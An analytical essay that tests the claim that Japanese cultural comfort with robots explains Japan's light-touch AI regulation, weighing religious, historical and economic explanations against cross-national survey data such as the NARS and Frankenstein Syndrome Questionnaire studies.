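# Japanese Attitudes to Robot Autonomy and Their Effect on AI Governance

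## The claim that Japan is at ease with autonomous robots

Japan is one of the world's leading makers of robots, and writers in Japan and abroad have long described the Japanese as more comfortable with robots than Europeans or Americans are. Some of them now argue that ease with robots helps explain why the Japanese government promotes artificial intelligence (AI) and regulates it lightly, and why the country has been quiet in debates about machines escaping human control. The relevant evidence comes from religion and history, surveys and experiments, factories and care homes, and law and diplomacy.

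Japan also has a practical reason to want robots, because it is short of workers. Udinmwen (2026), in *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*, reported that the population will probably fall by almost 11 million by 2040, the year by which the government wants 10 million AI robots in use. The target comes from the AI Robotics Strategy, *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (Cabinet Secretariat, 2026), which described the labour shortage as structural and worsening across many industries and regions. It put Japan's share of the world market for industrial robots, used mainly in car and semiconductor plants, at about 70% in 2024. Japan is weak in service robots, which work in places such as warehouses and shops, although the world market for them is already much larger than the one for industrial robots. The strategy blamed this weakness partly on a home market that was slow to develop outside manufacturing.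 That is surprising in a country said to love robots, but the obstacles the strategy listed were cost and the work of setting robots up, not people's feelings about them.

### Who makes the claim

Joi Ito, a Japanese entrepreneur who then directed the MIT Media Lab, made a very bold version of the claim for a popular audience in *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, a July 2018 essay for *Wired*. Ito traced Western wariness of robots to religion and the history of industrial-scale slavery. The Japanese, he wrote in the full text at the MIT Media Lab, have "no fear of our new robot overlords" and are rather looking forward to them. He gave the usual explanations, citing Shinto, the native religion, in which spirits inhabit objects as well as living things, and friendly robots in comics such as *Astro Boy*. Taro Aso, then deputy prime minister, drew the same contrast about work.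 He told a panel in Manila that Westerners think a robot will steal their job, while in Japan robots lighten the ordinary person's load, as Chandran reported in *Japan, unlike the West, is not scared of robots stealing jobs*.

Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who wrote white papers on digital governance at Japan's economy ministry, used culture to help explain Japan's AI regulation when he spoke in March 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), he named an ageing population and a "robot-friendly culture" as the reasons policymakers had pushed AI adoption so strongly. CSIS's report *Norms in New Technological Domains* is more guarded. It describes Japan's preference for innovation and for soft law (guidelines and voluntary commitments that carry no legal penalty) as influenced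 by its culture and social background.

The newest strong version of this claim comes from Hiroshi Mikitani, the founder of the online retailer Rakuten, in a January column, *Japan's AI optimism translates into AI-friendly policies* (Mikitani, 2026). He contrasted marked optimism about AI in Japan with pessimism elsewhere and attributed the country's permissive rules to that optimism. The cultural explanation has critics in Japan too. In *Japan Doesn't Love AI As Much As You Think It Does*, Allen (2026) found it slightly Orientalist, arguing that nobody cites Puritan ideas of good and evil to explain why Americans use chatbots.

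### The four links

Few writers assert the whole argument in one place. Put together, it has four links:

1. Japanese culture shapes how people in Japan feel about robots.
2. Those feelings extend to machines that act without a human.
3. Public attitudes shape government policy on AI.
4. That policy shapes what Japan does in international work on AI safety.

If a reader gives each of the four links a 70% chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24% chance of holding (0.7⁴). The figures are only an illustration, but they show that even excellent evidence that the Japanese like robots would settle little about AI governance.

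Culture might not explain Japanese attitudes to robots. Japanese respondents might be no warmer towards robots than people elsewhere who answer the same questions, or they might be warmer because workers are scarce. Aso's remark fits the labour-shortage explanation as well as it fits the one based on comics. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month* describes decades of pop-culture robots and a favourable public outlook as "perhaps not coincidentally" related, which hints at a cause but shows only a correlation. The causation could also run the other way. Sabanovic (2014) studied how Japanese robotics researchers invoke culture in their technical work. If engineers, companies and ministries promote a "robot culture" to win support for robots, then that culture is partly a product of the industry whose success it is supposed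 to explain.

People can like robots and still want someone to supervise them. The claim that Japan is at ease with autonomous robots would therefore be wrong if acceptance there fell as steeply as elsewhere, and to as low a level, when robots made more of the decisions. Comparing average warmth towards robots in general cannot detect this, so researchers have to vary how much the robot does by itself, or at least ask about it.

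Recent events weaken the argument that Japanese attitudes to robots explain AI policy. In the first half of 2024 two official and party publications pointed towards new legislation to regulate AI more comprehensively, according to CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. By February 2025 an expert committee under the Cabinet Office favoured existing laws and voluntary measures by business. Public feeling about robots is unlikely to have swung one way and back within a year. In the CSIS transcript Habuka gave different reasons for the outcome: the difficulty of assessing advanced models, the American retreat from AI regulation under President Trump, European worries about overregulation, and an election in October 2024 that fragmented the Diet, Japan's parliament.

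Habuka also gave the best defence of the cultural explanation. He said that Japan's basic approach has hardly changed since about 2016, and that the 2024 proposals were an exception, probably made under the influence of Europe and the United States. Culture might then explain the long-run approach, and foreign politics the exception. This is possible, but it requires a public that is at ease with AI. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes a pessimistic public, and suggests economic discontent and low trust in government, business and the media as causes. If the public is distrustful, something other than public comfort is keeping the rules light.

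People who use culture to explain Japan's conduct abroad disagree about what that culture has produced. The Hiroshima AI Process is the international framework for governing advanced AI that Japan launched as chair of the G7 in 2023. Mikitani's column, in Khabarhub's reprint (2026), treats it as part of the same approach as Japan's friendly rules at home. Yamakawa, an AI researcher who co-founded the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, lists a culture of coexistence with AI among the reasons why Japan tends to be passive in discussions of existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The same culture is thus used to explain both leadership and silence. These explanations could both be true if Japan leads on voluntary codes and stays out of arguments about extinction, but an explanation that fits any conduct is hard to test. It would count against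 a link between culture and conduct abroad if Japan took positions abroad that its domestic policy did not predict, or if its alliance with the United States, the rotation of the G7 chair or the size of its technical staff predicted them better. The timing already poses a difficulty for the link, because Japan launched the Process shortly before its governing party proposed stricter rules at home.

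### Degrees of autonomy

Robot autonomy is the degree to which a machine senses, decides and acts without a person directing each step. One imaginary machine can illustrate every degree.

A small wheeled robot that carries groceries along a pavement can have different degrees of autonomy. In full teleoperation, a remote operator watches its camera feed and steers it the whole way, and the robot decides nothing. If engineers add a sensor that stops the wheels when a pedestrian steps in front, the robot overrides the operator in that one case. At the next stage, software steers the robot between junctions and the operator only approves each road crossing. Later, the robot also crosses roads by itself, and one operator watches ten robots, taking control only when one stops and signals for help. This is still teleoperation, but only for difficult situations. At the final stage, nobody watches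 while the robot picks its route, judges gaps in traffic and selects a response when a child sits down in front of it. The company learns of mistakes from the log or from complaints.

The robot has looked the same and done the same job at every stage. A survey that showed people a photograph of it and asked whether they would like one in their street would not measure attitudes to each stage separately unless the question specified who was in control.

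Japanese industry is moving along this scale. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat described robots as changing from machines that accurately repeat predefined motions into systems that recognise a situation and choose an action. This change depends on physical AI, which senses the physical world and acts on it through a robot, vehicle or other machine.

Officials have also begun to name the positions that a person can occupy in such an arrangement. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), published in July 2026, wrote that people should retain responsibility for decisions as they use more AI, and attached a footnote with three concepts:

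- **Human in the loop:** a person takes direct part in the process by which the AI carries out the task.
- **Human on the loop:** a person designs and monitors the process as a whole, while the AI carries out the task.
- **Human in the lead:** people control AI as a tool and keep the initiative in making decisions and creating value.

The Cabinet Office presented these as concepts still under discussion, so the footnote provides terms but imposes no duties. On the delivery route, the operator who approves each crossing is in the loop, and the operator with ten screens is on the loop. Full teleoperation falls outside the scheme because no AI carries out the task. The final stage also falls outside it, unless somebody still monitors the fleet more loosely.

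"In the lead" is defined by who holds the initiative, not by how often a person has to act, so it is not another point on the same line. A shopkeeper who decides what the robots are for and can withdraw them might claim to be in the lead over a fleet that nobody watches. An operator who approves every crossing on the software's recommendation is in the loop but leads very little. A government could therefore promise human leadership and still permit a lot of unsupervised operation.

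### Attitudes to what, exactly

People can hold at least four attitudes to the same robot. They may find its appearance pleasant or eerie, and think it useful or useless. They may or may not accept its acting without a person in control. They may also believe it deserves some moral consideration for its own sake, as an animal does. Only the third attitude bears directly on autonomy. Studies of "attitudes to robots" differ in which of the four they measure, and a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on another.

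Popular versions of the claim mix different attitudes to robots. Aso spoke about their usefulness. Ito moved from the absence of fear to the rights that robots might deserve, which is a matter of moral standing. One of Ito's examples, from a talk in the late 1980s, was a Japanese factory robot that wore a cap, had a name and counted as a colleague. The Cabinet Secretariat notes that most industrial robots before the recent advances in AI replayed motions that a person had taught them. The workers were therefore very probably fond of a machine that made no decisions of its own.

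*What America Could Learn From Asia's Robot Revolution*, published in The MIT Press Reader, similarly generalizes from limited evidence. It infers a similar moral status for humans and robots from Buddhist funerals for robotic pets, then cites a survey in which 92% of Koreans thought robots should have social roles, while 53% of American participants saw them as tools. It concludes that Asians in general find robots useful. The respondents in that comparison were not Japanese, and a preference for robots in social roles does not clearly show how much supervision people think robots need.

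One version of the argument does link moral standing to independence. A June column in The Japan Times (2025) describes a Japanese researcher who wants AI safety work to aim at partnership with machines. According to NDTV, which reprinted the column, he expects Asian cultures to find it easier to see machines as peers than as adversaries. Treating a machine as a peer means not supervising its every step, so this view implies some acceptance of autonomy. However, it is the position of one researcher and the people who signed his statement, not a measure of public opinion.

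Attitudes to robots also need to be distinguished from attitudes to AI software, since a welding arm may contain no AI and a chatbot has no body. The Cabinet Office's plan discusses agentic AI at length. These systems pursue a goal by planning, acting, checking the results and revising their approach, and the dangers the plan associates with them include cyberattacks that the software devises and carries out alone. People can see a delivery robot coming and step around it, but they cannot see such software at work, so affection for *Astro Boy* is weak evidence of how they feel about it. Japan is also not a heavy user of AI, despite its robot-friendly reputation. According to the Cabinet Office, the gap in usage between Japan and other growing countries had widened by 2025. Low use does not suggest special enthusiasm, though it does not establish dislike either.

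Mikitani's column treats AI and robots as one subject without saying so. In the version Khabarhub ran as *Will Japan Be the World's Next AI Leader?* (2026), the evidence of optimism is an Ipsos survey in which a quarter of Japanese respondents felt anxious about AI's expected effect on their lives, the lowest share in 32 countries. The column's example of a friendly policy is copyright law that lets companies train AI models on other people's work. Neither the survey nor the law involves robots or shows whether people in Japan would let a machine act without someone in control.

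## Religious, historical and economic explanations

Writers who think Japanese culture makes people warm towards robots disagree about which part of the culture is responsible. Some point to religion, others to comics or to the absence of certain Western fears. Their critics argue that officials and engineers created much of this robot-loving culture, or that Japanese workers accepted robots simply because robots did not take their jobs.

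### Spirits in tools

The religious explanation rests on animism, the belief or feeling that objects and natural things have a spirit or inner life. *‘Rinri’* (Kitano, 2006) describes this explanation in detail. In Shinto tradition the sun, mountains and trees each have a spirit, and Japanese people later extended this belief to everyday objects. Before the modern era they often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of its first use, when they believed it acquired its spirit. Some Japanese still take broken tools to a temple or shrine for ritual burning, and some take their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray against accidents. In December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took a humanoid called Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for robot safety and the success of the industry.

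Kitano linked animism to *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which she explained as the reasonable way to keep order and harmony among people who know their place. In her account, a robot becomes part of this order through its owner. If the owner treats it properly, the robot should respect the owner and behave well. Years of close use lead the owner to feel that the robot has a spirit and to grow attached to it. Kitano warned against confusing this spirit with the independent minds of robots in Western science fiction, because a robot has its identity only while its owner is using it.

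Other versions of the religious explanation rely on Buddhism. Osamu Tezuka, who created *Astro Boy*, said that the Japanese draw no line between man and the world of insects and rocks, and so accept robots easily. Ito quoted the remark as a comment on Buddhism. Kureha (2021), a philosopher at Yamaguchi University, pointed out in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots") that writers who stress Shinto contrast Japan with the West, while those who stress Buddhism contrast East Asia with Western Europe. If Buddhism explains Japanese acceptance of robots, Japan should not stand out from its neighbours in this respect.

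Kureha also objected that believing an object has a soul is different from being friendly to it. A person who hits a faulty television is treating it as a living thing, but not as a friend. In Japanese folklore, tools that acquire souls after long use sometimes curse people. He found some support for the claim about souls, since Japanese students in surveys had been more willing than British, Irish or American students to say that objects can have souls. He found little support for the claim about friendliness.

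### Rebellious creations and friendly comics

*Who is Afraid of the Humanoid?* (Kaplan, 2004) traces Western fear of humanoid robots, and its absence in Japan, to how people define a human being. Western thinkers have long explained people by comparing them with machines, for example by using the pump as a model for the heart. Each new machine that does something human then leaves less that is unique to humans. If the Japanese do not define themselves against machines, a humanoid does not threaten their idea of what a human is.

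MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, gave a longer history of the same idea. Copernicus, Darwin and Freud each damaged the belief that humans are special, and intelligent machines may damage it again. Buddhist and neo-Confucian thought never placed humans at the centre of the universe, so these developments challenged it less. MacDorman and colleagues accepted that few Japanese today believe Shinto or Buddhism is literally true, but argued that both shaped attitudes to technology as Japan modernised.

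Ito speculated that slave-owning societies' fear of being overthrown by the people they oppressed may now contribute to Western fear of robots. Japan had something like slavery, but never on an industrial scale. The origin of the robot story fits this explanation only partly. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rebel, and Čapek took it from a Czech word for serf labour. The story involves forced labour, but not the colonial slavery that Ito had in mind. Ito also repeated a Japanese professor's argument that the Luddites smashed looms because the West dislikes the idea of things having spirits. An economic explanation seems much simpler, since the looms were eliminating the Luddites' jobs.

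Japanese comics offered different stories about robots. Tezuka's *Astro Boy*, serialised from 1951, has a robot hero who feels human emotions and fights crime. Under this explanation, people who grew up with friendly fictional robots expect real ones to be friendly. MacDorman and colleagues reported that some robotics professors and students told interviewers that comic-book robots had drawn them into the field, although other researchers doubted such accounts.

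Most of the other heroes on their list are under human control, however. Ironman, who appeared in 1956, is a robot that a boy detective operates by remote control. Gundam is a giant suit of armour with a pilot inside. A child who loved these comics learned to admire teleoperation, or something close to it, at least as much as robot autonomy.

### How a robot-loving nation might be made

Selma Sabanovic, who has written of "inventing" a robotics culture, suggested with two colleagues that planned policies and publicity may have led Japan to see itself as a "robot nation". On this view, promoters presented robots as a continuation of Japanese tradition, so successfully that the public and foreign visitors now repeat the claim. Kureha drew on similar work by other researchers, who found that government, industry and universities had advertised the uniqueness of Japan's robot culture to increase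 demand.

People also began applying the animism argument to machines fairly recently. The earliest version Kureha could find was a 1973 speech by the anthropologist Tadao Umesao to an industrial design congress in Kyoto. Umesao told the designers that the gods had lost much of nature to development and were moving into buildings, machines and tools. His evidence was that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and set rice cakes before their telephones and televisions. Kitano took much of her account of spirits in tools from a 1985 book by Mitsukuni Yoshida, a historian of science. The carmaker Mazda published the book, so a manufacturer helped to circulate the idea, though that does not make the book wrong.

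Engineers also give such explanations. Atsuo Takanishi, whose laboratory at Waseda University helped develop the robot that Tmsuk took to the shrine, wrote an account of Japanese robotics that included the country's peaceful history, its old clockwork dolls, comics, religion and even the way the Japanese use their brains. MacDorman and colleagues noted that Japanese researchers commonly gave Shinto animism as a reason why Japan accepts robots, but none admitted to believing in animism personally.

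The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson made a more political argument in her 2017 book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, which Kureha discusses. In 2011 the city of Nanto gave Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, a family register, the document that records Japanese citizens by household. The seal's Japanese developer counted as its father. Foreigners cannot have such a register unless they become citizens, even if they have lived in Japan for many years. Robertson concluded that Japan gives special treatment to whatever belongs to the Japanese nation, human or robot, whereas Western countries give it to humans. Ito had cited a similar event, the city of Niiza's entry of Astro Boy in its register of residents, as a sign that robots are part of the Japanese psyche. City governments made both decisions, so neither is good evidence of what residents felt.

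Robertson has expressed some scepticism about religious explanations, but she also described robots as "living things within the Shinto universe" in a 2010 article quoted by Gygi (2018) in *Robot Companions*. Gygi objected that this picture of Shinto as an ancient, egalitarian religion of nature comes more from Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s than from early Japan, whose religion historians know very little about. He thought scholars who explain modern robots by ancient animism are reproducing the government's attempt to brand Japan as a robot kingdom.

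It is easier to show that people promoted a robot culture than to show that the promotion changed anyone's feelings, because advertisers often appeal to feelings that already exist. To tell whether feelings changed, researchers would need to know how the Japanese felt about robots before the campaigns, and these critics offer no such measurements. The promotion continues today. *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (Gray, 2026), a Stanford master's thesis, studies how Japanese robotics communities, institutions and public initiatives are building coexistence between humans and robots.

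### Job security and immigration

For a time, the usual explanation within Japan for the spread of robots was economic. In *Popularity of Robots in Japan*, written when the country had about 70% of the world's robots, Miyanaga noted that Japanese sociologists generally attributed it to working conditions. Miyanaga thought this explanation neglected tradition.

MacDorman and colleagues described how the economic mechanism worked up to 2008. Large Japanese firms offered long-term employment in exchange for loyalty, and a company that installed robots usually retrained the workers whose tasks the robots took over. A welder replaced by a robot could therefore keep earning a wage. American companies more often dismissed such workers. By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States.

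Restrictions on immigration strengthened the case for robots. Japan had long considered bringing in foreign labour problematic, and some planners preferred robots that care for the elderly to a large influx of foreign health workers. Robertson linked the policy of introducing familiar, Japanese robots to the refusal of immigration. The government now gives the labour shortage as its main reason for wanting robots, and the shortage makes the choice between robots and foreign workers more pressing.

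Engineers' skills may have added to the effect. The psychologist Sara Kiesler suggested to MacDorman and colleagues that once Japan had trained many robotics engineers for its factories, those engineers began to create new markets for their skills. These economic explanations do not assume that anyone is fond of robots.

### Where the explanations disagree

Suppose a Japanese car plant installs robots and dismisses half its workers. If animism or comics explain Japanese warmth toward robots, the workers should be angry with the management but not with the robots, or at least less angry with the robots than American workers would be. If job security explains it, they should turn against robots much as workers elsewhere do. Kureha expected something like the second outcome. He thought that lifetime employment had broken down and that a new wave of robots might therefore meet opposition that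 the industrial robots of the 1980s did not.

The other explanations imply differences between groups of people. If comics matter, Japanese people who were already adults in 1951 should have been cooler towards robots than their children. If promotion matters, people should be warmest towards robots where the campaigns were most intense, and should express more warmth in public than they feel in private. If animism matters, Japanese people who feel that objects have spirits should be warmer towards robots than those who feel this less strongly.

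The history of robot consecration in Japanese factories counts against a strong form of the religious explanation. In the early 1980s many factories held ceremonies to consecrate new robots, but they stopped as the number of robots grew. Gygi takes this last point from a scholar who himself credits Shinto for Japan's acceptance of robots. The factories may have stopped because consecrating hundreds of machines would be tedious, so the workers' beliefs need not have changed. Still, the robots' novelty explains the ceremonies at least as well as a settled belief that every robot has a spirit.

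### A direct test of the religious explanation

Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, came closest to testing whether religion explains the difference between countries. They surveyed 1,802 adults in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. To measure what they called moral care for robots, they took short stories that psychologists use to study attitudes to hurting people and replaced the victim with a robot. The 13 resulting situations include somebody firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods, leaving one out in the rain, and telling one that it is too ugly to stand at an entrance. Respondents looked at pictures of three humanoid robots and then rated each act from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable).

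Japanese respondents showed more moral care than Americans, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as a medium effect. The two groups still overlap a lot. If the scores follow roughly a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese respondent would score higher than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time.

Ikari and colleagues then examined which beliefs were associated with moral care within each country. They measured religious belief, attendance at religious places, animism, and anthropocentrism (the view that humans are superior to everything else and matter most). The table shows the size of each association, adjusted for age, gender, education, empathy and experience with robots. A value of 0.19 means respondents one standard deviation higher on that measure scored, on average, 0.19 standard deviations higher on moral care.

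| Measure | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Animism | −0.07 | +0.19 |
| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Religious belief | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Religious attendance | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |

The figures for belief and attendance come from a separate calculation that left out animism and anthropocentrism. When the researchers analyzed all the measures together, belief and attendance no longer helped predict moral care, so the values associated with religion were better predictors than belief or attendance.

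In Japan, more animistic people showed more moral care for robots, which supports part of the religious explanation. In the United States, they showed slightly less. Ikari and colleagues pointed out that a Japanese publicity campaign cannot be why anthropocentric Americans care less about robots, so the American result is also hard to explain by promotion. But the associations are modest. In Japan, the gap between women and men (0.35) was larger than the effect of animism, and all the measured factors combined accounted for only 17% of the variation in moral care, compared with 29% in the United States.

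A bigger problem is that average levels of animism were the same in both countries, so they cannot explain why the Japanese respondents cared more about robots. The religious explanation could still hold in two ways. The researchers left out the part of the animism questionnaire about divinity in nature because it was too close to Shinto, and the countries may differ there. Animism may also mean different things in the two countries. Ikari and colleagues suggested that Japanese animism relates to whether people believe a robot can think and feel, while Americans, who draw a sharper line between humans and machines, may be repelled by a robot that seems too human. They proposed this to explain the results, and it needs to be tested separately.

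Their own figures cast doubt on their further claim that anthropocentrism is the main driver of the difference between the countries. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on anthropocentrism. Even with the stronger American association, this would explain only about 0.07 (0.34 × 0.22), roughly a seventh of the gap in moral care.

The survey also provides some evidence against the comics explanation, which relies on Japan's greater exposure to robots. Japanese and American respondents reported the same amount of contact with robots and robot-related media, and in both countries people with more contact showed slightly less moral care. However, this measure combined watching robots on television with touching and building them, and Japanese respondents may not have counted a cartoon character such as Doraemon as a robot.

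None of these associations establishes causation. A tender-hearted person might feel sorry for both an old coat and a robot without any influence from Shinto. Only 2% of the Japanese sample gave Shinto as their religion, and about three quarters said they had none. The researchers adjusted for empathy, but they did not ask about cruelty to humans, so the Japanese respondents may have been stricter about mistreatment in general. The measures also overlap, because the animism score included questions about whether the average robot is conscious and whether a computer has a mind of its own. Anyone who answers yes has an obvious reason to object to shooting a robot. Fondness for robots could also make people more animistic, rather than the reverse. An experiment that made some people feel more animistic and then measured their attitudes to robots would provide better evidence.

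### Whether a spirit makes independence acceptable

Even if the religious explanation is entirely right and the Japanese do feel that robots have spirits, it would not follow that they accept robots acting without a person in control. None of the survey's 13 situations covered this. In one, a user throws a robot to the floor after it damages some furniture. A respondent could find the throwing completely unacceptable and still want someone to supervise the robot near the furniture.

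Japanese religious history has many examples of people revering objects without expecting them to act on their own. Buddhist priests consecrated statues so that the Buddha would be truly present in them, but nobody expected the statues to move. Gygi recounted a legend from 1082 in which a statue of Amida Buddha came down from its altar and walked with the priest Eikan, who was so astonished that he stopped walking. People could also revere something and still control it. Japanese whalers held memorial services for whales out of awe and fear rather than kindness, according to a historian of religion whom Kureha cited. In the early modern period, the shogunate and the villages saved Japan's forests for practical reasons, by planting trees and restricting felling.

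Kitano's version of animism can be read as giving a reason to be uneasy about autonomy. In her account, a robot has a spirit because its owner uses it, and it belongs to an order in which people who overstep their position are condemned. The more a robot does by itself, the weaker its tie to an owner becomes. A delivery robot that belongs to a distant company and passes strangers on the pavement has hardly any such tie. Kitano nevertheless expected society to accept autonomous or intelligent robots easily because of the belief in their spirits. She did not explain how a spirit that depends on the owner's use would lead people to accept a robot that operates without its owner.

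Kitano's argument could more plausibly explain light supervision through people's expectations of robots. She wrote that the Japanese expect robots to behave ethically and to be safe, harmonious and useful. People with that expectation might not ask for much oversight because they do not foresee bad behaviour, and their acceptance could disappear after a serious accident. Kitano had worked on several government robot projects, including one on rescue robots, and had rarely found an occasion to discuss the ethics of using robots.

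## Questionnaires comparing attitudes to robots across countries

Religion, comics and job security can explain Japanese warmth towards robots only if the Japanese are warmer towards them than other people are. Since at least 2005, researchers have tested this by asking people in several countries to respond to the same statements. Some found that the Japanese viewed robots more favourably than Europeans did, others found the opposite, and two questionnaires have each produced both results.

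### The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale

Many of the comparisons use NARS, the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale. Tatsuya Nomura of Ryukoku University in Japan and his colleagues built it from people's own written descriptions of their anxieties about robots. Respondents rate 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements fall into three groups, which Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues set out in *The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale and Reactions to Robot Behaviour*.

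| Group | Statements | Examples | Possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with robots | 6 | Feeling nervous just standing in front of a robot; feeling uneasy in a job that involves using robots | 6–30 |
| Social influence of robots | 5 | Robots being a bad influence on children; something bad happening if robots became living beings | 5–25 |
| Emotions in interaction | 3 | Feeling relaxed while talking with a robot; making friends with a robot that had emotions | 3–15 |

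The three emotion statements are the only favourable ones. Researchers reverse the scores for these statements before adding up the scores in each group of statements, so a higher total always means a more negative attitude. Some report the average score per statement instead of the sum.

Because 11 of the 14 statements are negative about robots, scores depend partly on how readily people agree with statements in general. Someone who strongly agrees with every statement scores 58 out of 70, and someone who strongly disagrees with them all scores 26, although neither has expressed a coherent view. A country where people are reluctant to disagree with survey statements will therefore look hostile to robots. The scale is also poor at detecting enthusiasm, since people who love robots and people who find them boring can both deny feeling nervous. *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient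 Care* describes a newer scale, GAToRS, which measures positive and negative attitudes separately, both for respondents' own feelings and for their hopes and fears about society.

Three NARS statements concern robot autonomy. Respondents say whether they would hate the idea of robots or artificial intelligences making judgements (statement 9), whether something bad might happen if they depend on robots too much (statement 11), and whether robots will dominate society (statement 14). Statement 9 is in the interaction group, where it has the same weight as the statement about feeling nervous using a robot in front of other people. The other two are in the social influence group, along with the worry about children. The international comparisons report scores only for whole groups of statements, so readers cannot tell how respondents in any country answered the ones about autonomy.

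Even statement 9 differs between languages. The Japanese version in Bartneck's *Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (NARS) Translations* is about whether it is unpleasant to hear words such as "artificial intelligence" or "judgement by robots", while the English version is about machines actually judging things. A Japanese respondent could be untroubled by the words and still object to a robot deciding who gets a hospital bed.

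### Students and robot-dog enthusiasts

The earliest of these studies contradicted the popular claim. Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, gave NARS to 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them university students. The Japanese were more worried than the others about robots' influence on society, and the difference was statistically significant. The three nationalities did not differ significantly on interaction or emotion. The researchers suggested that the Japanese see more of robots and so know more about what robots can and cannot do.

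A larger study by Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, surveyed 467 people from seven countries. Of these, 237 were recruited at universities and 230 through online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Americans were the least negative about interaction (1.49 on the five-point scale) and about social influence (2.32). The Japanese were the third least negative on both (1.75 and 2.63), but the most negative about emotions (2.84).

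Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese are concerned about the impact of robots on society, but their averages give this little support. On the social influence of robots, the Japanese were significantly less negative than the Germans, and their average negativity was also lower than that of the British, Chinese and Mexicans. The study is stronger evidence that the Japanese were not unusually positive about robots than that they were unusually worried.

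The averages also depend heavily on where the respondents came from. The table gives social influence scores for four of the countries. (The published breakdown has its labels in the wrong order, but its figures reproduce the national averages if one reads them country by country with the university respondents first.)

| Country | All respondents | Universities | Aibo communities |
|---|---|---|---|
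| Japan | 2.63 | 3.17 | 2.27 |
| Germany | 2.94 | 3.25 | 2.43 |
| Netherlands | 2.61 | 2.69 | 2.42 |
| United States | 2.32 | 2.40 | 2.27 |

Japanese university respondents scored 0.90 higher than Japanese enthusiasts of the robot dog Aibo, a difference almost three times the overall gap of 0.31 between Japan and Germany. The two countries differed by only 0.08 among university respondents and 0.16 among Aibo enthusiasts. Most of the overall gap arose because enthusiasts made up 60% of the Japanese respondents but 38% of the Germans. If each country had supplied equal numbers of both groups, the gap would have been about 0.12.

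The university column does match the 2005 result that the Japanese worried more than the Dutch, but this is probably not independent confirmation. The university groups from Japan, the Netherlands and China had 54, 28 and 20 members, almost the same numbers as in 2005, so they may well have been mostly the same people.

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, a later study also from before 2025, compared the Dutch and the Japanese in two experiments. In the first, the Japanese were less negative, in contrast to the earlier comparison, averaging 38.0 on the full NARS against 43.6 for the Dutch, but the difference just missed statistical significance. In the second, the averages were practically equal, at 36.3 and 36.1.

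### The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire

A questionnaire built from Japanese anxieties may leave out what worries people elsewhere. Nomura therefore developed a new one with Dag Sverre Syrdal and Kerstin Dautenhahn of the University of Hertfordshire, using statements that people in both Japan and Britain had volunteered. They called it the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire. The name refers to an idea they drew from Kaplan, that Westerners treat creating artificial beings as a taboo in itself. Respondents rate 30 statements about humanoid robots from 1 to 7.

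*The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire*, a study from the early 2010s by Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn, found Japanese people more negative about humanoid robots than Westerners. It compared 146 Westerners with a subsample of Japanese people matched by age and gender. The Japanese had less positive attitudes to humanoids (4.29 against 4.97) and less trust in the people who make them (3.88 against 4.56). They also had stronger objections of principle (3.06 against 2.55), such as the view that developing humanoids is blasphemous. The averages for general negative attitudes were very close, at 4.31 and 4.23.

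In early 2014, the same three researchers, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, got the opposite result. *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK* reports their survey of 100 people in each country, recruited by a survey company. Half were in their twenties and half in their fifties, with equal numbers of men and women. The British respondents had more negative feelings about humanoids than the Japanese, and nationality accounted for about 11% of the variation in negative-feeling scores. The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall expectations of humanoids or in the belief that making them is blasphemous.

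Recruitment is again the most likely reason for the reversal. In the earlier study, a professional survey company recruited the Japanese participants, while the Westerners, whose median age was 25, answered advertisements on social media and the University of Hertfordshire's intranet. People who volunteer for a survey about humanoids probably like them more than members of a commercial panel do. The 2014 study is the fairer comparison because it recruited in the same way in both countries, though it was small and left out people in their thirties and forties.

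The 2014 score for negative feelings is an imperfect measure of hostility to robots, however, because it included agreement that developers should compensate the victims if humanoids cause accidents. A person who is fond of robots could easily agree with that, and a British respondent who did so raised Britain's score.

Neither result gives much support to Kaplan's theory. If Westerners regard making artificial beings as a transgression, they should be more likely than the Japanese to call it blasphemous. But the Japanese agreed more that it is blasphemous in the earlier study, and the two countries were about equal in 2014.

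The questionnaire did show a difference in how positive and negative attitudes were related. Among the Westerners in the earlier study, those with more positive attitudes tended to have fewer negative ones, with a correlation of −0.39 (where −1 would be perfect opposition and 0 no relation). Among the Japanese, the correlation was 0.01. In 2014, Japanese respondents in their twenties who expected more from humanoids even tended to have more negative feelings about them (0.38). Some of this may come from people who agree with whatever they read. But if the pattern is real, many Japanese people both welcome robots and worry about them, so ranking countries from robot-loving to robot-fearing doesn't describe their attitudes well.

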